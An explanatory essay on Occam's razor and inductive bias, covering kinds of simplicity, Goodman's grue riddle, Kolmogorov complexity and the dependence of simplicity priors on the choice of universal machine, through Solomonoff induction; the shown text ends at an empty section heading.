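# Is Complexity an Illusion? Simplicity, Occam's Razor and the Inductive Bias of Learning Systems

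## What it means to call an explanation simple

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simpler of the hypotheses that fit the data. It is named after William of Ockham, a 14th-century English philosopher and theologian. Nearly every field that draws conclusions from evidence uses some version of it, including physics, statistics, psychology and machine learning. But the people who use it disagree about what makes one hypothesis simpler than another, and about why we should prefer the simpler one.

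In *Preferring Simplicity*, the economists Gilboa and Samuelson (2009) imagine two commuters, Sally and Lisa, who want to know when a bus runs between their home and a new office. They check six consecutive 12-hour periods, writing 1 if the bus ran and 0 if it did not, and get 0 1 0 1 0 1. Sally concludes that the bus runs in even-numbered periods, so she expects 0 1 0 1 0 1 again over the next six. Lisa concludes that the entry for period n is the nth digit after the point when 43/128 is written in binary, which is 0.0101011 followed only by zeros. She therefore expects the bus to run in the next period and never again.

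Both rules reproduce the six observations exactly. Lisa could equally have chosen 42/128, which implies that the bus has already made its last trip, or 87/256, which implies that it runs for two more periods and then stops. Every fraction from 21/64 up to, but not including, 22/64 begins 010101 in binary, and any finite continuation of that sequence matches one of these fractions. They also include 1/3, whose binary expansion is Sally's rule. Observing more periods narrows the interval, but each narrower interval still contains fractions that give different predictions for the next period.

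Each of these rules is a hypothesis, a candidate explanation of the data. A learner is any person, animal or machine that forms hypotheses from data, and its hypothesis class is the set of hypotheses it can choose from. Sally and Lisa do equally well on the data they have, but they will differ in generalisation, which means being right about cases outside that data. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it choose one hypothesis over others that fit equally well. A simplicity bias is an inductive bias that favours hypotheses that are simple by some stated measure.

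An inductive bias can take the form of a prior, the probabilities a learner gives to hypotheses before seeing the data. Suppose Sally starts out giving "even periods" a probability of 1 in 10 and "digits of 43/128" a probability of 1 in 10,000. After the six observations, the first hypothesis is still 1,000 times as probable as the second, because each implied exactly those observations. Only the seventh period can distinguish them, and Sally has to decide before then whether to walk to the bus stop.

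### Why the data cannot choose alone

Gilboa and Samuelson proved a theorem about the commuters' predicament. In their basic model, a fixed, deterministic rule produces a stream of 0s and 1s. The learner has a set of hypotheses that can be put in a numbered list and that includes the true rule. For each possible finite record, at least one hypothesis fits. A learner who judges hypotheses only by fit, and who favours neither those that predict 0 next nor those that predict 1, is right half the time in the long run, no better than chance. A learner who ranks the hypotheses in advance, and always predicts with the highest-ranked one that has made no mistake so far, has a long-run success rate of 100%.

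The proof is short. Only finitely many hypotheses rank above the true one. Any that differs from the truth about some period will eventually make a wrong prediction and be eliminated. Once the last of these is gone, the learner is using the true rule, or another that makes all the same predictions, and never needs to switch again. A learner without a ranking may also find the true rule, but nothing makes it keep that rule, and it soon switches to another hypothesis that fits just as well.

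Simplicity plays no part in that argument. As Gilboa and Samuelson point out, the ranking could reflect plausibility, aesthetic taste or social convention, and the argument doesn't single out any measure of simplicity as the right one. Their reworked paper, *Subjectivity in Inductive Inference* (2011), treats simplicity as one subjective criterion among several. The ranking must, however, place only finitely many hypotheses above any given one. Suppose a learner ranks hypotheses by how early they predict a bus, and the bus never runs. The true hypothesis, "no bus, ever", then ranks below all the others, so the learner expects a bus in every period and is always wrong, which is worse than tossing a coin. The theorem is therefore a good argument for having some inductive bias, but it gives little reason for that bias to favour what people would ordinarily call simple.

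Sally's preference may come from knowing that buses often run by day and stop at night, and have nothing to do with simplicity. Gilboa and Samuelson accept that reading; they claim only that the preference comes from somewhere other than the six observations. They give another example, an intelligence test that asks for the next number after 1, 2, 4, 8. Most people double and answer 16. A test-taker called Lloyd answers 7, because the formula −(1/3)n⁴ + (7/2)n³ − (73/6)n² + 18n − 8 produces the four given numbers and then 7. (A polynomial of this degree has five coefficients, so it can be made to fit the four given numbers and any fifth.) Perhaps Lloyd is just bad at guessing what examiners want, but to learn that from earlier tests, he would have to extend a pattern in the examiners' behaviour, and countless hypotheses fit that pattern too.

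### Five things that go by the name of simplicity

Almost everyone finds Sally's rule simpler than Lisa's, but people can mean different things when they call one hypothesis simpler than another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* lists ten such meanings, and they can conflict. Five senses matter most across philosophy, statistics and machine learning.

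The oldest sense of simplicity is having few entities or causes, which philosophers usually call parsimony. Entities can be counted as individual things or as kinds of things, and most philosophers mean kinds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity*. On that count, a theory that treats minds and bodies as two kinds of thing is less parsimonious than one that treats everything as physical, however many bodies there are. Counting kinds takes judgment, because physicists who find a new particle made of familiar parts in an unfamiliar arrangement could count it as a new kind or as more of the same. Laypeople seem to value parsimony too. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, cite psychological studies in which laypeople often preferred explanations that appealed to fewer causes.

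A hypothesis can also be simple because it takes few words or symbols to state. Its description length is the number of symbols or bits needed to state it in a given language. The most famous formal version is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Philosophers often call this kind of simplicity elegance, and it can conflict with parsimony. When nineteenth-century astronomers found that the known planets strayed from their predicted orbits, they postulated another planet, Neptune, which nobody had yet observed, rather than complicate the laws of motion. This added an entity but kept the laws short. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such trade-offs as typical.

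Statisticians more often count adjustable parameters, the numbers in a hypothesis that are estimated from the data. A straight line, y = a + bx, has two, and a parabola, y = a + bx + cx², has three. The philosopher Karl Popper connected this count with how easily evidence can refute a theory. Some straight line passes through any two data points with different values of x, so it takes at least three points to show that no line fits. For parabolas, it takes at least four. But the count describes a whole family of curves. Once the parameters are given specific values, as in y = 2 + 3x, a single point off the curve refutes the hypothesis, whether the curve is a line or a parabola. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, Popper's measure therefore doesn't distinguish the simpler of two fully specified curves.

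Low flexibility is also a property of a whole hypothesis class, but it concerns how many different patterns of data the class could have fit. Dubova and colleagues call it parsimony by constraints and contrast it with parsimony by components, which is measured by counting causes, variables or mechanisms. In their example, a model in which a new drug has no effect allows only one outcome, while a model in which the drug could have any effect, good or bad and of any size, fits any trial result.

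People often use the number of parameters to measure flexibility, and this usually works. It fails for the family of waves y = a sin bx, which has two adjustable parameters, as a straight line does. The two are equally simple by that count, but the waves are far more flexible. For example, the wave y = sin 2.5x lies above the horizontal axis at x = 1, below it at x = 2 and above it again at x = 3. No straight line can do this, since a line crosses the axis at most once. Increasing b squeezes the waves closer together, and for any number of suitably placed points on the axis, the family includes a wave for every pattern of above and below. In the terms of learning theory, the family has unlimited capacity.

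A theory can also be complex in its components but simple in its constraints. Dubova and colleagues give the example of quantum electrodynamics, the physical theory of how light and charged matter interact, which has many components but makes extremely precise predictions with very little room for adjustment. On their account, the two kinds of parsimony go together when the components can adjust to the data, or when scientists are unsure which components belong in the model. A component that is already fixed makes the theory larger but no more flexible.

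The remaining sense is how easily a person can grasp a hypothesis, remember it and work out what follows from it. This differs from brevity. "The digits of 43/128" is a short phrase, but few people could continue the sequence from it without pencil and paper. Ease also varies between users, since a person who thinks in binary would find Lisa's rule easier. Ease is useful, but it is weak evidence about the world. Sober (2026), in *Ockham's Razor*, grants that people find simple theories easy to understand and beautiful, but denies that this shows why simplicity should bear on whether a theory is true.

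These differences have divided scientists. Galileo thought a theory was simpler if planets moved in perfect circles rather than ellipses. Kepler replied that ellipses let him use far fewer orbits and bring all the planetary motions under three laws. Each had a case by his own standard, since Galileo was judging the shape of the curve and Kepler the number of curves and laws.

Sober describes a more recent dispute of the same type, over whether chimpanzees understand what others can see. In experiments where a human takes food away on seeing or hearing a chimpanzee reach for it, the chimpanzees learn to reach without being seen or heard. Sceptics say that the chimpanzees have only learned how to respond to the human's behaviour, which requires no mental ability beyond the capacity to represent behaviour that everyone already agrees they have. Their opponents answer that the sceptics need a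 new explanation for each experiment, while a single hypothesis about mind reading covers them all. Both sides appeal to parsimony, so a general preference for parsimony can't settle the dispute without an argument for whether to count mental abilities or separate explanations in this case.

### The razor and its namesake

Ockham's own maxim, in the translation Sober uses, was that "plurality should not be posited without necessity". The better-known line about not multiplying entities beyond necessity goes back to John Punch, a seventeenth-century Irish Franciscan, who called it a common axiom and did not credit it to Ockham. The idea is older than Ockham. Medieval philosophers took from Aristotle the principle that nature does nothing in vain, by which he meant that it is in the nature of animals to have features that are good for them. Newton later applied the same phrase to the whole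 universe. Neither Ockham nor Punch was talking about adjustable parameters, description length or the flexibility of a hypothesis class, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the link between modern versions of the razor and the historical Ockham very tenuous.

Modern versions of the razor differ in strength as well as in what they count. John Stuart Mill held that if cause A is enough to explain an event, there is no point in adding a further cause B. Sober calls this a razor of silence, because a person who follows it takes no view on whether B is real. A person who follows the stronger razor of denial prefers the hypothesis that A is present and B is absent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most scientists who appeal to the razor seem to be arguing for this stronger conclusion. It is harder to defend than silence, because a lack of evidence for B is not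 by itself evidence against B.

### Three open questions

How simple an explanation is may depend on the terms used to state it. A circle of radius a has the equation r = a when points are described by their distance and direction from the centre, and x² + y² = a² in horizontal and vertical coordinates. The curve is the same, but the second formula is longer. If every measure of simplicity depends on the terms of description in this way, then perhaps complexity is not a property of the world at all. The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett argues for this view in *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024), where he calls complexity "an illusion created by abstraction", meaning that it arises from the limited set of terms through which a system describes the world.

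The online notebook *Occam's Razor* (2016) says that people clearly prefer simple hypotheses, but that it is much less clear whether they should. Whether the preference is justified may depend on what it is for. Someone might believe that the simpler hypothesis is more likely to be true, or might adopt it as a working theory because it is convenient or quick to test. An argument for adopting it as a working theory need not show that it is more likely to be true.

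A machine that has learned Sally's bus timetable might store a single rule about even numbers, or a long table with a separate entry for every period it has seen or expects to see. Both designs make identical predictions for the periods in the table, so nobody could tell them apart by their predictions alone. Their internal structure begins to matter when the machine meets a period the table doesn't cover, or when the bus company changes the timetable and the machine has to revise either one rule or a thousand entries.

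## Why simplicity depends on the language of description

A change of coordinates can lengthen a circle's equation without changing any predictions. The choice of language matters more when it changes which hypothesis looks simplest and the competing hypotheses make different predictions about unobserved cases. In 1954 the philosopher Nelson Goodman described an example using an invented colour word.

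### Green and grue

Given a future time t, a thing is grue if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. A thing doesn't have to change colour to be grue. An emerald that a gemmologist examined last year and found to be green is grue, and it will still be both green and grue after t.

Suppose the gemmologist's notebook records many emeralds, all examined before t and all green. Every one is also grue, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains, these records support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the next emerald first examined after t will be green if all emeralds are green, and blue if all emeralds are grue.

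"Grue" seems odd to an English speaker because its definition mentions a date. One early reply, which the encyclopedia traces to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, was to generalise only with words whose definitions mention no particular time or place. Goodman answered with a second invented word, "bleen". A thing is bleen if it is examined before t and is blue, or is not examined before t and is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic words would define "green" as "examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen", so for them "green" is the word whose definition mentions a date. The definitions have the same form in both directions, so no test of grammar or meaning can separate the good words from the bad ones.

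A change of description language can change which of two hypotheses is simpler, a problem called language relativity. An English speaker can say "all emeralds are green" in four words, but has to spell out the rival hypothesis as "every emerald is green if someone examines it before t, and blue if not". Someone whose language has "grue" and "bleen" as its basic words can state that rival as "all emeralds are grue", but has to spell out the green hypothesis as "every emerald is grue if someone examines it before t, and bleen if not". If both speakers apply Occam's razor by counting words, they will make conflicting predictions about the next emerald.

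People can see that something is green without looking at a calendar, but this is a fact about human eyes, not about the two vocabularies. Anyone who wants to favour "green" has to appeal to something outside the languages, and philosophers have tried this in two main ways.

Goodman himself favored "green" over "grue" because people have used "green" in many past predictions and "grue" in almost none, which makes "green" better entrenched. When two conflicting hypotheses have equally good records, the one with the better entrenched words overrides the other. Goodman says we may project a hypothesis onto new cases if it has some support, no known counterexamples and some cases still to check, and if it overrides every hypothesis that conflicts with it.

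Entrenchment describes how people choose their words, and Goodman didn't think anyone could justify it more deeply. But in a community that had always sorted gems into grue and bleen, the same rule would favour grue. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, which Cambridge University Press put online in 2022, argues that entrenchment doesn't solve the problem.

The other reply is that "green" is the better word because of what the world is like, whatever words people use. It draws on the philosopher David Lewis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction*, he held that for any set of possible things, however mixed, there is a property of belonging to that set. Grue is therefore as real a property as green. But only some properties are natural, meaning that sharing them makes things genuinely alike. The encyclopedia's *Natural Properties* contrasts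 being electrically charged with being both electrically charged and not part of a fish, and lists green and grue as another such pair.

Lewis took scientific laws to be what follows from the system of truths that best balances simplicity against informativeness. He required the system to be stated in words for natural properties, because if any vocabulary were allowed, even an enormous theory could be made to look simple. Someone could define F as the property that things have exactly when the theory is true, and shrink the whole theory to "everything is F".

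Lewis, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), says that physics discovers which properties are natural along with the laws. If physicists can find no satisfactory system of laws without a previously unsuspected property, such as the "colours" of quarks, that is an excellent reason to believe in it. This is a fair description of physics, but it doesn't give a learner a language to start from. If a satisfactory system has to be simple, the learner must measure simplicity to discover the natural properties, but it can't do that without already knowing them.

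The online note *Naturalness and Projectibility* points out that Lewis listed many uses for natural properties but never included solving Goodman's riddle, although another philosopher, Anthony Quinton, did. The note suggests that Lewis either found the solution too obvious to mention or thought it didn't work.

### From sentences to programs

Perhaps the trouble comes from measuring simplicity in ordinary words. In his essay *Occam's Razor*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls the novelist Robert Heinlein's joke that the simplest explanation is that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it. The sentence is short only because the speaker and the listener already know the word "witch". They could shorten it by agreeing to say "Fnord!" instead, but somebody would first have to explain what "Fnord!" meant, and the explanation would be no simpler than before.

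Yudkowsky makes the same point about lightning. To most people, an angry thunder god seems simpler than Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism, because humans have a built-in vocabulary for anger but not for calculus. But it is far easier to write a computer program that simulates Maxwell's equations than one that simulates an angry mind, so Maxwell's equations are the simpler explanation if we measure explanations by the programs they require.

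Kolmogorov complexity, named after the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, is the exact version of this idea. Take a computer U that reads a program made of 0s and 1s and prints a string of 0s and 1s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string s on U is the length, in bits, of the shortest program p that makes U print s:

K_U(s) = the smallest |p| such that U(p) = s

Here |p| means the length of p. A thousand zeros have low complexity on an ordinary computer, because a short loop prints them. The record of a thousand coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits. Fewer than one string in a thousand therefore has a program that short. No method can calculate the complexity of every string, so people have to approximate it.

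The definition still refers to a particular computer, U. Theorists require U to be a universal machine, meaning one that can simulate any other computer when given the right program. Infinitely many machines meet this requirement, but the invariance theorem limits how much an object's complexity can differ from one to another.

The proof takes only a few lines. Let U and V be universal machines. Since U can imitate V, there is some string x that turns U into V: whatever V prints when it reads p, U prints when it reads x followed by p. Choose the shortest such x and call its length c. Now let p be the shortest program that prints s on V. Then x followed by p prints s on U, and this combined program has length c + K_V(s). The shortest program for s on U can't be longer than that, so

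K_U(s) ≤ K_V(s) + c

The same argument with the machines exchanged gives K_V(s) ≤ K_U(s) + d, where d is the length of a program that makes V imitate U. Neither c nor d depends on s, so both stay fixed however long s is.

Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, call the length of the shortest description "asymptotically unique and objective". The word "asymptotically" matters because different description languages agree on this length only in the limit, as strings grow more complex.

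### A machine that reverses the order

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Markus Müller shows how greatly the complexity of a single string can differ between two universal machines. His example uses a million random bits, but a thousand are enough. Given a string r of 1,000 coin tosses and an ordinary universal machine U, we can build another machine, V, that starts by reading one bit. If the bit is 0, V prints r and stops. If it is 1, V runs the rest of its input on U. V is also universal, because it can run any program for U after a leading 1.

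Suppose the shortest program for 1,000 zeros on U takes 50 bits. The complexities then come out like this:

| String | On U | On V |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 zeros | 50 bits | 51 bits |
| r | about 1,000 bits | 1 bit |

The zeros are far simpler than r on U, but r is simpler than the zeros on V, even though r is a patternless record of coin tosses. The invariance theorem still holds. Imitating U on V takes 1 bit, so no string is more than 1 bit more complex on V than on U. Imitating V on U takes about 1,000 bits, because the imitation has to include r, and r is about 1,000 bits more complex on U than on V.

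For every string except r, the shortest program is exactly one bit longer on V than on U, so those strings keep their order. But a slightly larger change can rearrange as many strings as we like. Let the program 0 print a first string, 10 a second and 110 a third, and let the prefix 111 pass the rest of the input to U. Those three strings are now the simplest, in that order, whatever their order was on U.

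Muhlstein (2020) states the general result in *The Relativity of Induction*. For any finite set of hypotheses and any order we choose, some universal description language ranks them in that order from simplest to most complex. This holds after any finite amount of data, because we can reorder the hypotheses that still fit in the same way. In the case of the two commuters, on some universal machine the one-bit program 0 encodes "the digits of 43/128", while Sally's rule about even periods takes a longer program. A learner who built a prior from program lengths on that machine would side with Lisa.

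### How much a constant matters

The theorem and the example are compatible because we choose the machines and strings in a different order. In the theorem, we choose two machines first, and the constants then stay the same however complex the strings become. A disagreement of 1,000 bits is serious for a string with a complexity of 1,200 bits but trivial for one with a complexity of a billion bits. As complexity grows, the ratio between the two measurements approaches 1. In the example, we choose two strings first, and we can then always find a machine that reverses their order of complexity.

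The theorem guarantees that if one string is more complex than another on U by more than c + d bits, the total needed for the two machines to imitate each other, then it is also more complex on V. In the example, r is about 950 bits more complex than the string of zeros on U, while c + d is at least 1,000, so the theorem does not rule out the reversal. As Müller notes, a fixed constant matters little for long enough strings, but work in artificial intelligence and physics often deals with short ones.

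Yudkowsky thinks the choice of machine matters little. His default is the Turing machine, a simple idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. He says anyone who prefers another design faces "only a constant complexity penalty", which corresponds to the size of an interpreter, the program that lets one machine run code written for another.

The opposing view is that complexity lies in the relation between a phenomenon and whoever is describing it. For any phenomenon A, somebody can invent a language in which a single symbol stands for A. If A takes a long description in English, the invariance theorem implies only that the invented language would also take a long description in English. Similarly, if Anna lives next door to Ben, and Ben lives far from Carl, then Anna also lives far from Carl, but these distances don't make anybody's house remote in itself. A description length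 likewise relates a phenomenon to a language, and the theorem doesn't make it a property of the phenomenon alone.

Both sides accept the theorem but disagree about whether a bounded disagreement between languages is small enough to ignore. For Thor it probably is, at least among the programming languages that people actually use. An interpreter is a short program compared with a simulation of an angry mind, so switching between these languages should still leave Maxwell's equations as the much shorter explanation. Sally's and Lisa's rules might differ in length by a few dozen bits, so an ordinary change of programming language could reverse which one is shorter.

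Even the example of Thor depends on excluding some description languages. A human brain resembles machine V, with anger built in where V has r. If we count only what a brain would have to add to its existing equipment, Thor has a short description and Maxwell's equations have a long one, which is why the Norse explanation seemed simple. Yudkowsky would say that this count leaves out the complexity of anger. But descriptions on V leave out the complexity of r in the same way, and V is a legitimate universal machine under the theorem. To rule out the brain as the standard, he needs a further reason to prefer machines that have no such things built in.

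Muhlstein applies the relational view to science. When a theory looks complex, nobody can separate its complexity from that of the framework used to state it, because there is always another framework in which the theory looks simple. On this account, human judgments of simplicity are fairly stable because people inherit them from a long history of learning through evolution and culture, and people easily mistake that stability for a basic feature of learning. This resembles Goodman's appeal to entrenchment, but the history includes human evolution as well as habits of speech.

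### The search for a privileged machine

Most people would say that V is rigged and U is not. If that judgment had a mathematical basis, theorists could discard the rigged machines and measure simplicity on the rest. An obvious proposal is to use the smallest universal machine, since it would be too small to contain a thousand random bits.

The machine's size could be measured by the number of states and symbols in a Turing machine, gates in a circuit, or characters in an interpreter, and the smallest machine by one count may not be the smallest by another. Choosing between these counts requires a measure of simplicity for machines, but we needed the machine to measure simplicity in the first place, so the proposal is circular.

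Muhlstein gives a short, related proof that any language D comes out as the simplest when it is the default. Running another language on D requires some extra bits to imitate that language, while running D requires none. Even V comes out as the simplest when it is the default, because it needs no extra bits to run its own programs.

The proof appeals to symmetry, but V can imitate U with 1 bit, while U needs about 1,000 bits to imitate V. Müller tried to use this difference to find a measure that would not depend on any one machine. He considered a machine unnatural if other machines need many bits to imitate it.

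To turn this into a measure, he considered a universal machine reading random bits. After each bit, the machine behaves like another machine or like itself. For instance, V behaves exactly like U after reading a 1. A stream of random bits therefore produces a random walk from machine to machine. The walk visits only universal machines. After reading a 0, V can only print r and is no longer universal, so the walk always goes from V to U. Getting from U to V takes a long, specific sequence of bits, which occurs very rarely in a random stream.

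Müller hoped that this walk would have a fixed long-run probability of being at each machine, wherever it started. He could then use those probabilities as weights in an average over all universal machines, with rigged machines such as V getting very little weight. The average would give each string a probability, and from that a complexity, without anyone having to choose a machine.

Müller proved that the walk never settles down by constructing an endless chain of universal machines, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. M₁ reads one bit, M₂ reads two, and so on along the chain. If all the bits are 0, the machine turns into an ordinary universal machine. Otherwise it turns into the next machine in the chain. The probability of moving along the chain is 1/2 at M₁, 3/4 at M₂ and 7/8 at M₃, approaching 1. The product of all these probabilities is about 0.289, and a walk that starts at M₁ has at least that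 chance of following the chain forever. Since the walk can reach M₁ from any universal machine, it eventually drifts away from all of them, and the long-run probability of being at any particular machine is zero. Müller compares M₁ to a computer virus because it keeps imitating slightly modified copies of itself.

He also gave a second proof, which rules out much more. Suppose we relabel everything the machines print using a computable one-to-one rule, such as swapping 0s and 1s. The relabelled machines imitate one another exactly as easily as the originals do. Any weights that depend only on how easily machines imitate one another must therefore be the same for a machine and its relabelled version, and must give a string the same probability as its relabelled version. But different rules can turn one string into infinitely many others, which can't all have the same positive probability because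 the total would be more than 1.

The walk does have long-run probabilities on some smaller sets of machines. In Müller's example, every machine in the set has a reset word, and whenever that word appears in the input, the machine starts behaving like a fixed reference machine. The long-run probabilities exist because the walk keeps returning to the reference machine. But somebody has to choose the reset word and the reference machine. And if we relabel the outputs of the whole set, we get another set that works equally well, in which each relabelled string has the original string's probability.

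Müller illustrates the problem with a box of gas. To measure the complexity of the gas's exact state, a physicist must first write that state as a string, and could list the particles' positions before their velocities or the reverse. Any two such codes differ by a computable relabelling, and nothing about the gas makes one of them correct. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the constants will fail because of this ambiguity. He proves this only for his own method, and argues that any other method would face the same choice of code.

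The change from green and blue to grue and bleen is a computable relabelling. If a notebook lists emeralds by the date when someone first examined them, the relabelling leaves the entries before t alone and swaps "green" and "blue" in all the later ones. A machine that prints the original notebook and a machine that prints the altered one have equal standing in Müller's mathematics. A theorist could avoid Müller's conclusion by insisting that some codes describe the world better than others, as Lewis might have done with his natural properties, but would have to know already which colour words are the right ones to choose between the machines.

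## Whether enough evidence makes the choice of measure harmless

Even if no mathematical test can single out the right machine, the choice may not matter. Two learners with different measures of simplicity still see the same emeralds, and with enough evidence they may come to agree. To check this, we first have to turn a measure of simplicity into a prior.

### Short codes and high probabilities

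Suppose Sally regularly sends a friend a message naming one of her hypotheses about a bus route, and wants to use as few bits as possible on average. She should save the short codes for the hypotheses she will probably have to send. The ideal code length for a hypothesis with probability P is

L = −log₂ P

bits. A hypothesis with probability 1/2 gets 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 gets 10. Sally gave "even periods" a probability of 1 in 10, which comes to about 3.3 bits, and "digits of 43/128" a probability of 1 in 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. The difference of 10 bits is another way of writing odds of 1,000 to 1. Codes for single hypotheses need a whole number of bits, but Solomonoff (2009), in *Algorithmic Probability*, describes a method called arithmetic coding that avoids most of the rounding. If a model gives a whole text the probability S, the method stores the text in about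 −log₂ S bits.

We can also go from lengths to probabilities. If no codeword is the beginning of another, we can give each hypothesis the probability 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length of its codeword, and the total will never exceed 1. Every prior therefore corresponds to a code of this kind, and vice versa.

The forum post *Simplicity Priors are Tautological* concludes that a preference for simplicity is empty, because whatever a mind finds probable is short in the code that best suits that mind. A gemmologist who gives "all emeralds are grue" a probability of 1/2 can encode it in a single bit, so she too prefers the simplest hypothesis, and it seems that anyone would.

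That is correct if we choose the code after the prior, but it fails if we fix the language first, as a reply to the post argues. On the ordinary machine U, the record r of 1,000 coin tosses takes about 1,000 bits, so a prior built from program lengths on U gives it a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A learner who gives r a probability of 1/2 has a different prior, even if her private code for r is one bit long. The advice to prefer simple hypotheses therefore gets its content from the choice of language. Sterkenburg (2026) writes in *Solomonoff Induction*, a critical review of the theory, that simplicity is relative to a code exactly as high probability is relative to a probability distribution.

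### Solomonoff's prior

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, proposed a prior of this kind in the 1960s. Take a universal machine U that reads a stream of bits and writes another stream, which it can never erase. Feed it random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The probability of a string x is the chance that the output begins with x:

M_U(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over the programs p that make U print x first

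The sum leaves out any program that only adds bits to the end of another program already included. A 10-bit program turns up in random input with probability 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program with probability about one in a million, so short programs contribute most. To get the probability that the next bit is 1, the learner divides M_U(x1), the probability of x followed by a 1, by M_U(x). Some programs stop printing after x, so the probabilities of a 0 and a 1 can add up to less than 1. Theorists either rescale them or treat the shortfall as the chance that the string ends there.

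The choice of machine makes a large difference at first. Machine V prints r whenever its first input bit is 0, so it gives r a probability of at least 1/2. If the first 20 bits of the data match r, a learner using V assigns a probability close to 1 that the next bit will match too. But a single mismatch rules out r, and from then on V's predictions are identical to U's.

A property called dominance makes recovery possible in general. Suppose a program of c bits makes U imitate another universal machine W. Random input starts with that program with probability 2⁻ᶜ, and U then prints whatever W would print from random bits. So for every string x,

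M_U(x) ≥ 2⁻ᶜ × M_W(x)

The same argument works if we replace W with any process whose probabilities a program can calculate, because U's prior gives every such process some weight from the start. Solomonoff proved that if such a process produces the data, the learner's predictions converge, with probability 1, to the true probabilities.

He also put a limit on the total error, which is the squared gap between the predicted and true probabilities at each step, added up over the infinite future. The expected total is at most about 0.35 times the length, in bits, of the shortest program for the true process. For a 100-bit program, the limit is about 35. On a machine that needs 1,000 bits more, it rises to about 381. Both limits are finite, so the errors must shrink toward zero on either machine.

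Convergence with probability 1 allows exceptions. Saarinen (2025), in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, discusses random sequences on which Solomonoff's predictor fails to converge. Together, these sequences have probability zero under the process that generates the data, so they weaken the defence only slightly.

### How long a bad start lasts

Suppose the true hypothesis needs a program 1,000 bits longer than a false rival's. The learner then begins with odds of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1 against the true hypothesis. If the rival gives each observation a probability of one half, while the true hypothesis predicts each one with certainty, every observation doubles the odds in favour of the true hypothesis. The two are equally probable after 1,000 observations, and after 10 more the true hypothesis is about 1,000 times as probable as its rival. If each observation is only 10% more probable under the true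 hypothesis, it takes about 7,300 observations to reach even odds. If the rival predicts an outcome with certainty and is wrong, that single observation rules it out.

As with Sally's two rules, no number of observations can distinguish between hypotheses that predict all of them equally well. After we examine a million green emeralds before t, the odds between "all green" and "all grue" still equal the prior odds.

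The first emerald examined after t will refute one of the two hypotheses, but there are other versions of grue with later dates. A prior could give a probability of 2/3 to "every emerald is blue", 2/9 to "the first is green and the rest are blue", 2/27 to "the first two are green and the rest are blue", and so on for 1,000 hypotheses. Everything else, including "every emerald is green", would share the remaining 3⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If every emerald is green, a learner with this prior gives the next one at least a 2/3 chance of being blue 1,000 times in a row, and is wrong every time. This is consistent with Solomonoff's theorem, because the theorem's limit on errors grows with the negative base-2 logarithm of the true hypothesis's prior probability. Here that is at least 1,585 bits, which allows a great many mistakes.

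For a long time Solomonoff thought this dependence on the choice of machine was a serious flaw, and he looked for an objective machine. By 2009 he considered it desirable, because the choice lets a statistician include what she knows before seeing the data. On this view, V is a poor choice for most people but an excellent one for somebody with good reason to expect r. Solomonoff acknowledged that the choice can change the results considerably when samples are small, which is common in artificial intelligence.

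Wei Dai defends the universal prior more modestly in a comment on Benya's *I like simplicity, but not THAT much* (2014). He thinks the original motivation was only that it isn't too different from whichever prior is right, as long as a program can compute that prior, and never that the universal prior is itself the right one.

A theorem in Sterkenburg's review makes "not too different" exact. It measures the loss on each forecast as −log₂ of the probability given to what actually happened, so a forecast of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit and a correct forecast made with certainty has none. If the learner's prior is a weighted average that gives the right prior a weight of w, the learner's total loss never exceeds the right prior's by more than −log₂ w on any data, because the average gives every string at least w times the probability that the right prior gives it. With a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the excess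 is at most 1,000 bits. Over a million observations, this averages at most a thousandth of a bit each, but the whole excess could fall on the first thousand observations.

This is a strong defence for a learner with plenty of data and no urgent decisions, but it doesn't help Sally decide after six periods whether to walk to the bus stop. Wei Dai himself is wary of treating the universal prior as a standard for what people ought to believe, and suspects it may distract from the search for the right one.

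### Does convergence justify Occam's razor?

Some theorists have hoped to turn Solomonoff's result into a proof that preferring simplicity leads to the truth. Sterkenburg (2016) sets out the argument in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* and finds it suggested in many writings on the subject. The first premise is that Solomonoff's predictors have a distinctive preference for simplicity, in the sense that they favour data with short programs. The second is that they are reliable in essentially every case, meaning that their forecasts converge on the true probabilities. The conclusion is that predictors that prefer simplicity are reliable in essentially every case.

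The proof of convergence "in essentially every case" assumes that the source of the data is effective, which means that a program can at least compute estimates that approach the source's probabilities from below, though it can't necessarily compute how close they are.

Sterkenburg then uses a theorem that Wood, Sunehag and Hutter published in 2013. Every Solomonoff predictor is also a weighted average of all the effective hypotheses, with effective weights. Conversely, every such average is the Solomonoff predictor for some universal machine. We can therefore describe the same predictors without mentioning program length.

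In those terms, the first premise is that the predictors assume an effective source, and the second is that they are reliable if the source is effective. It follows that the predictors do well when their assumption is true. This is uncontroversial, but it does not support simplicity.

The second premise is an instance of a general fact that a weighted average over any list of hypotheses converges on the truth if the truth is on the list and every weight is positive. The same proof would work if the weights favoured the longest programs in some range, or the thousand versions of grue.

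The weights affect how fast a learner improves. The limit on total error is lower for hypotheses with larger weights, so a learner who favours short programs will do better early on if the truth has a short program. A defender of the razor could point to this advantage, but doing so assumes that simple hypotheses are a good bet, which the argument was supposed to show.

### Neth's dilemma

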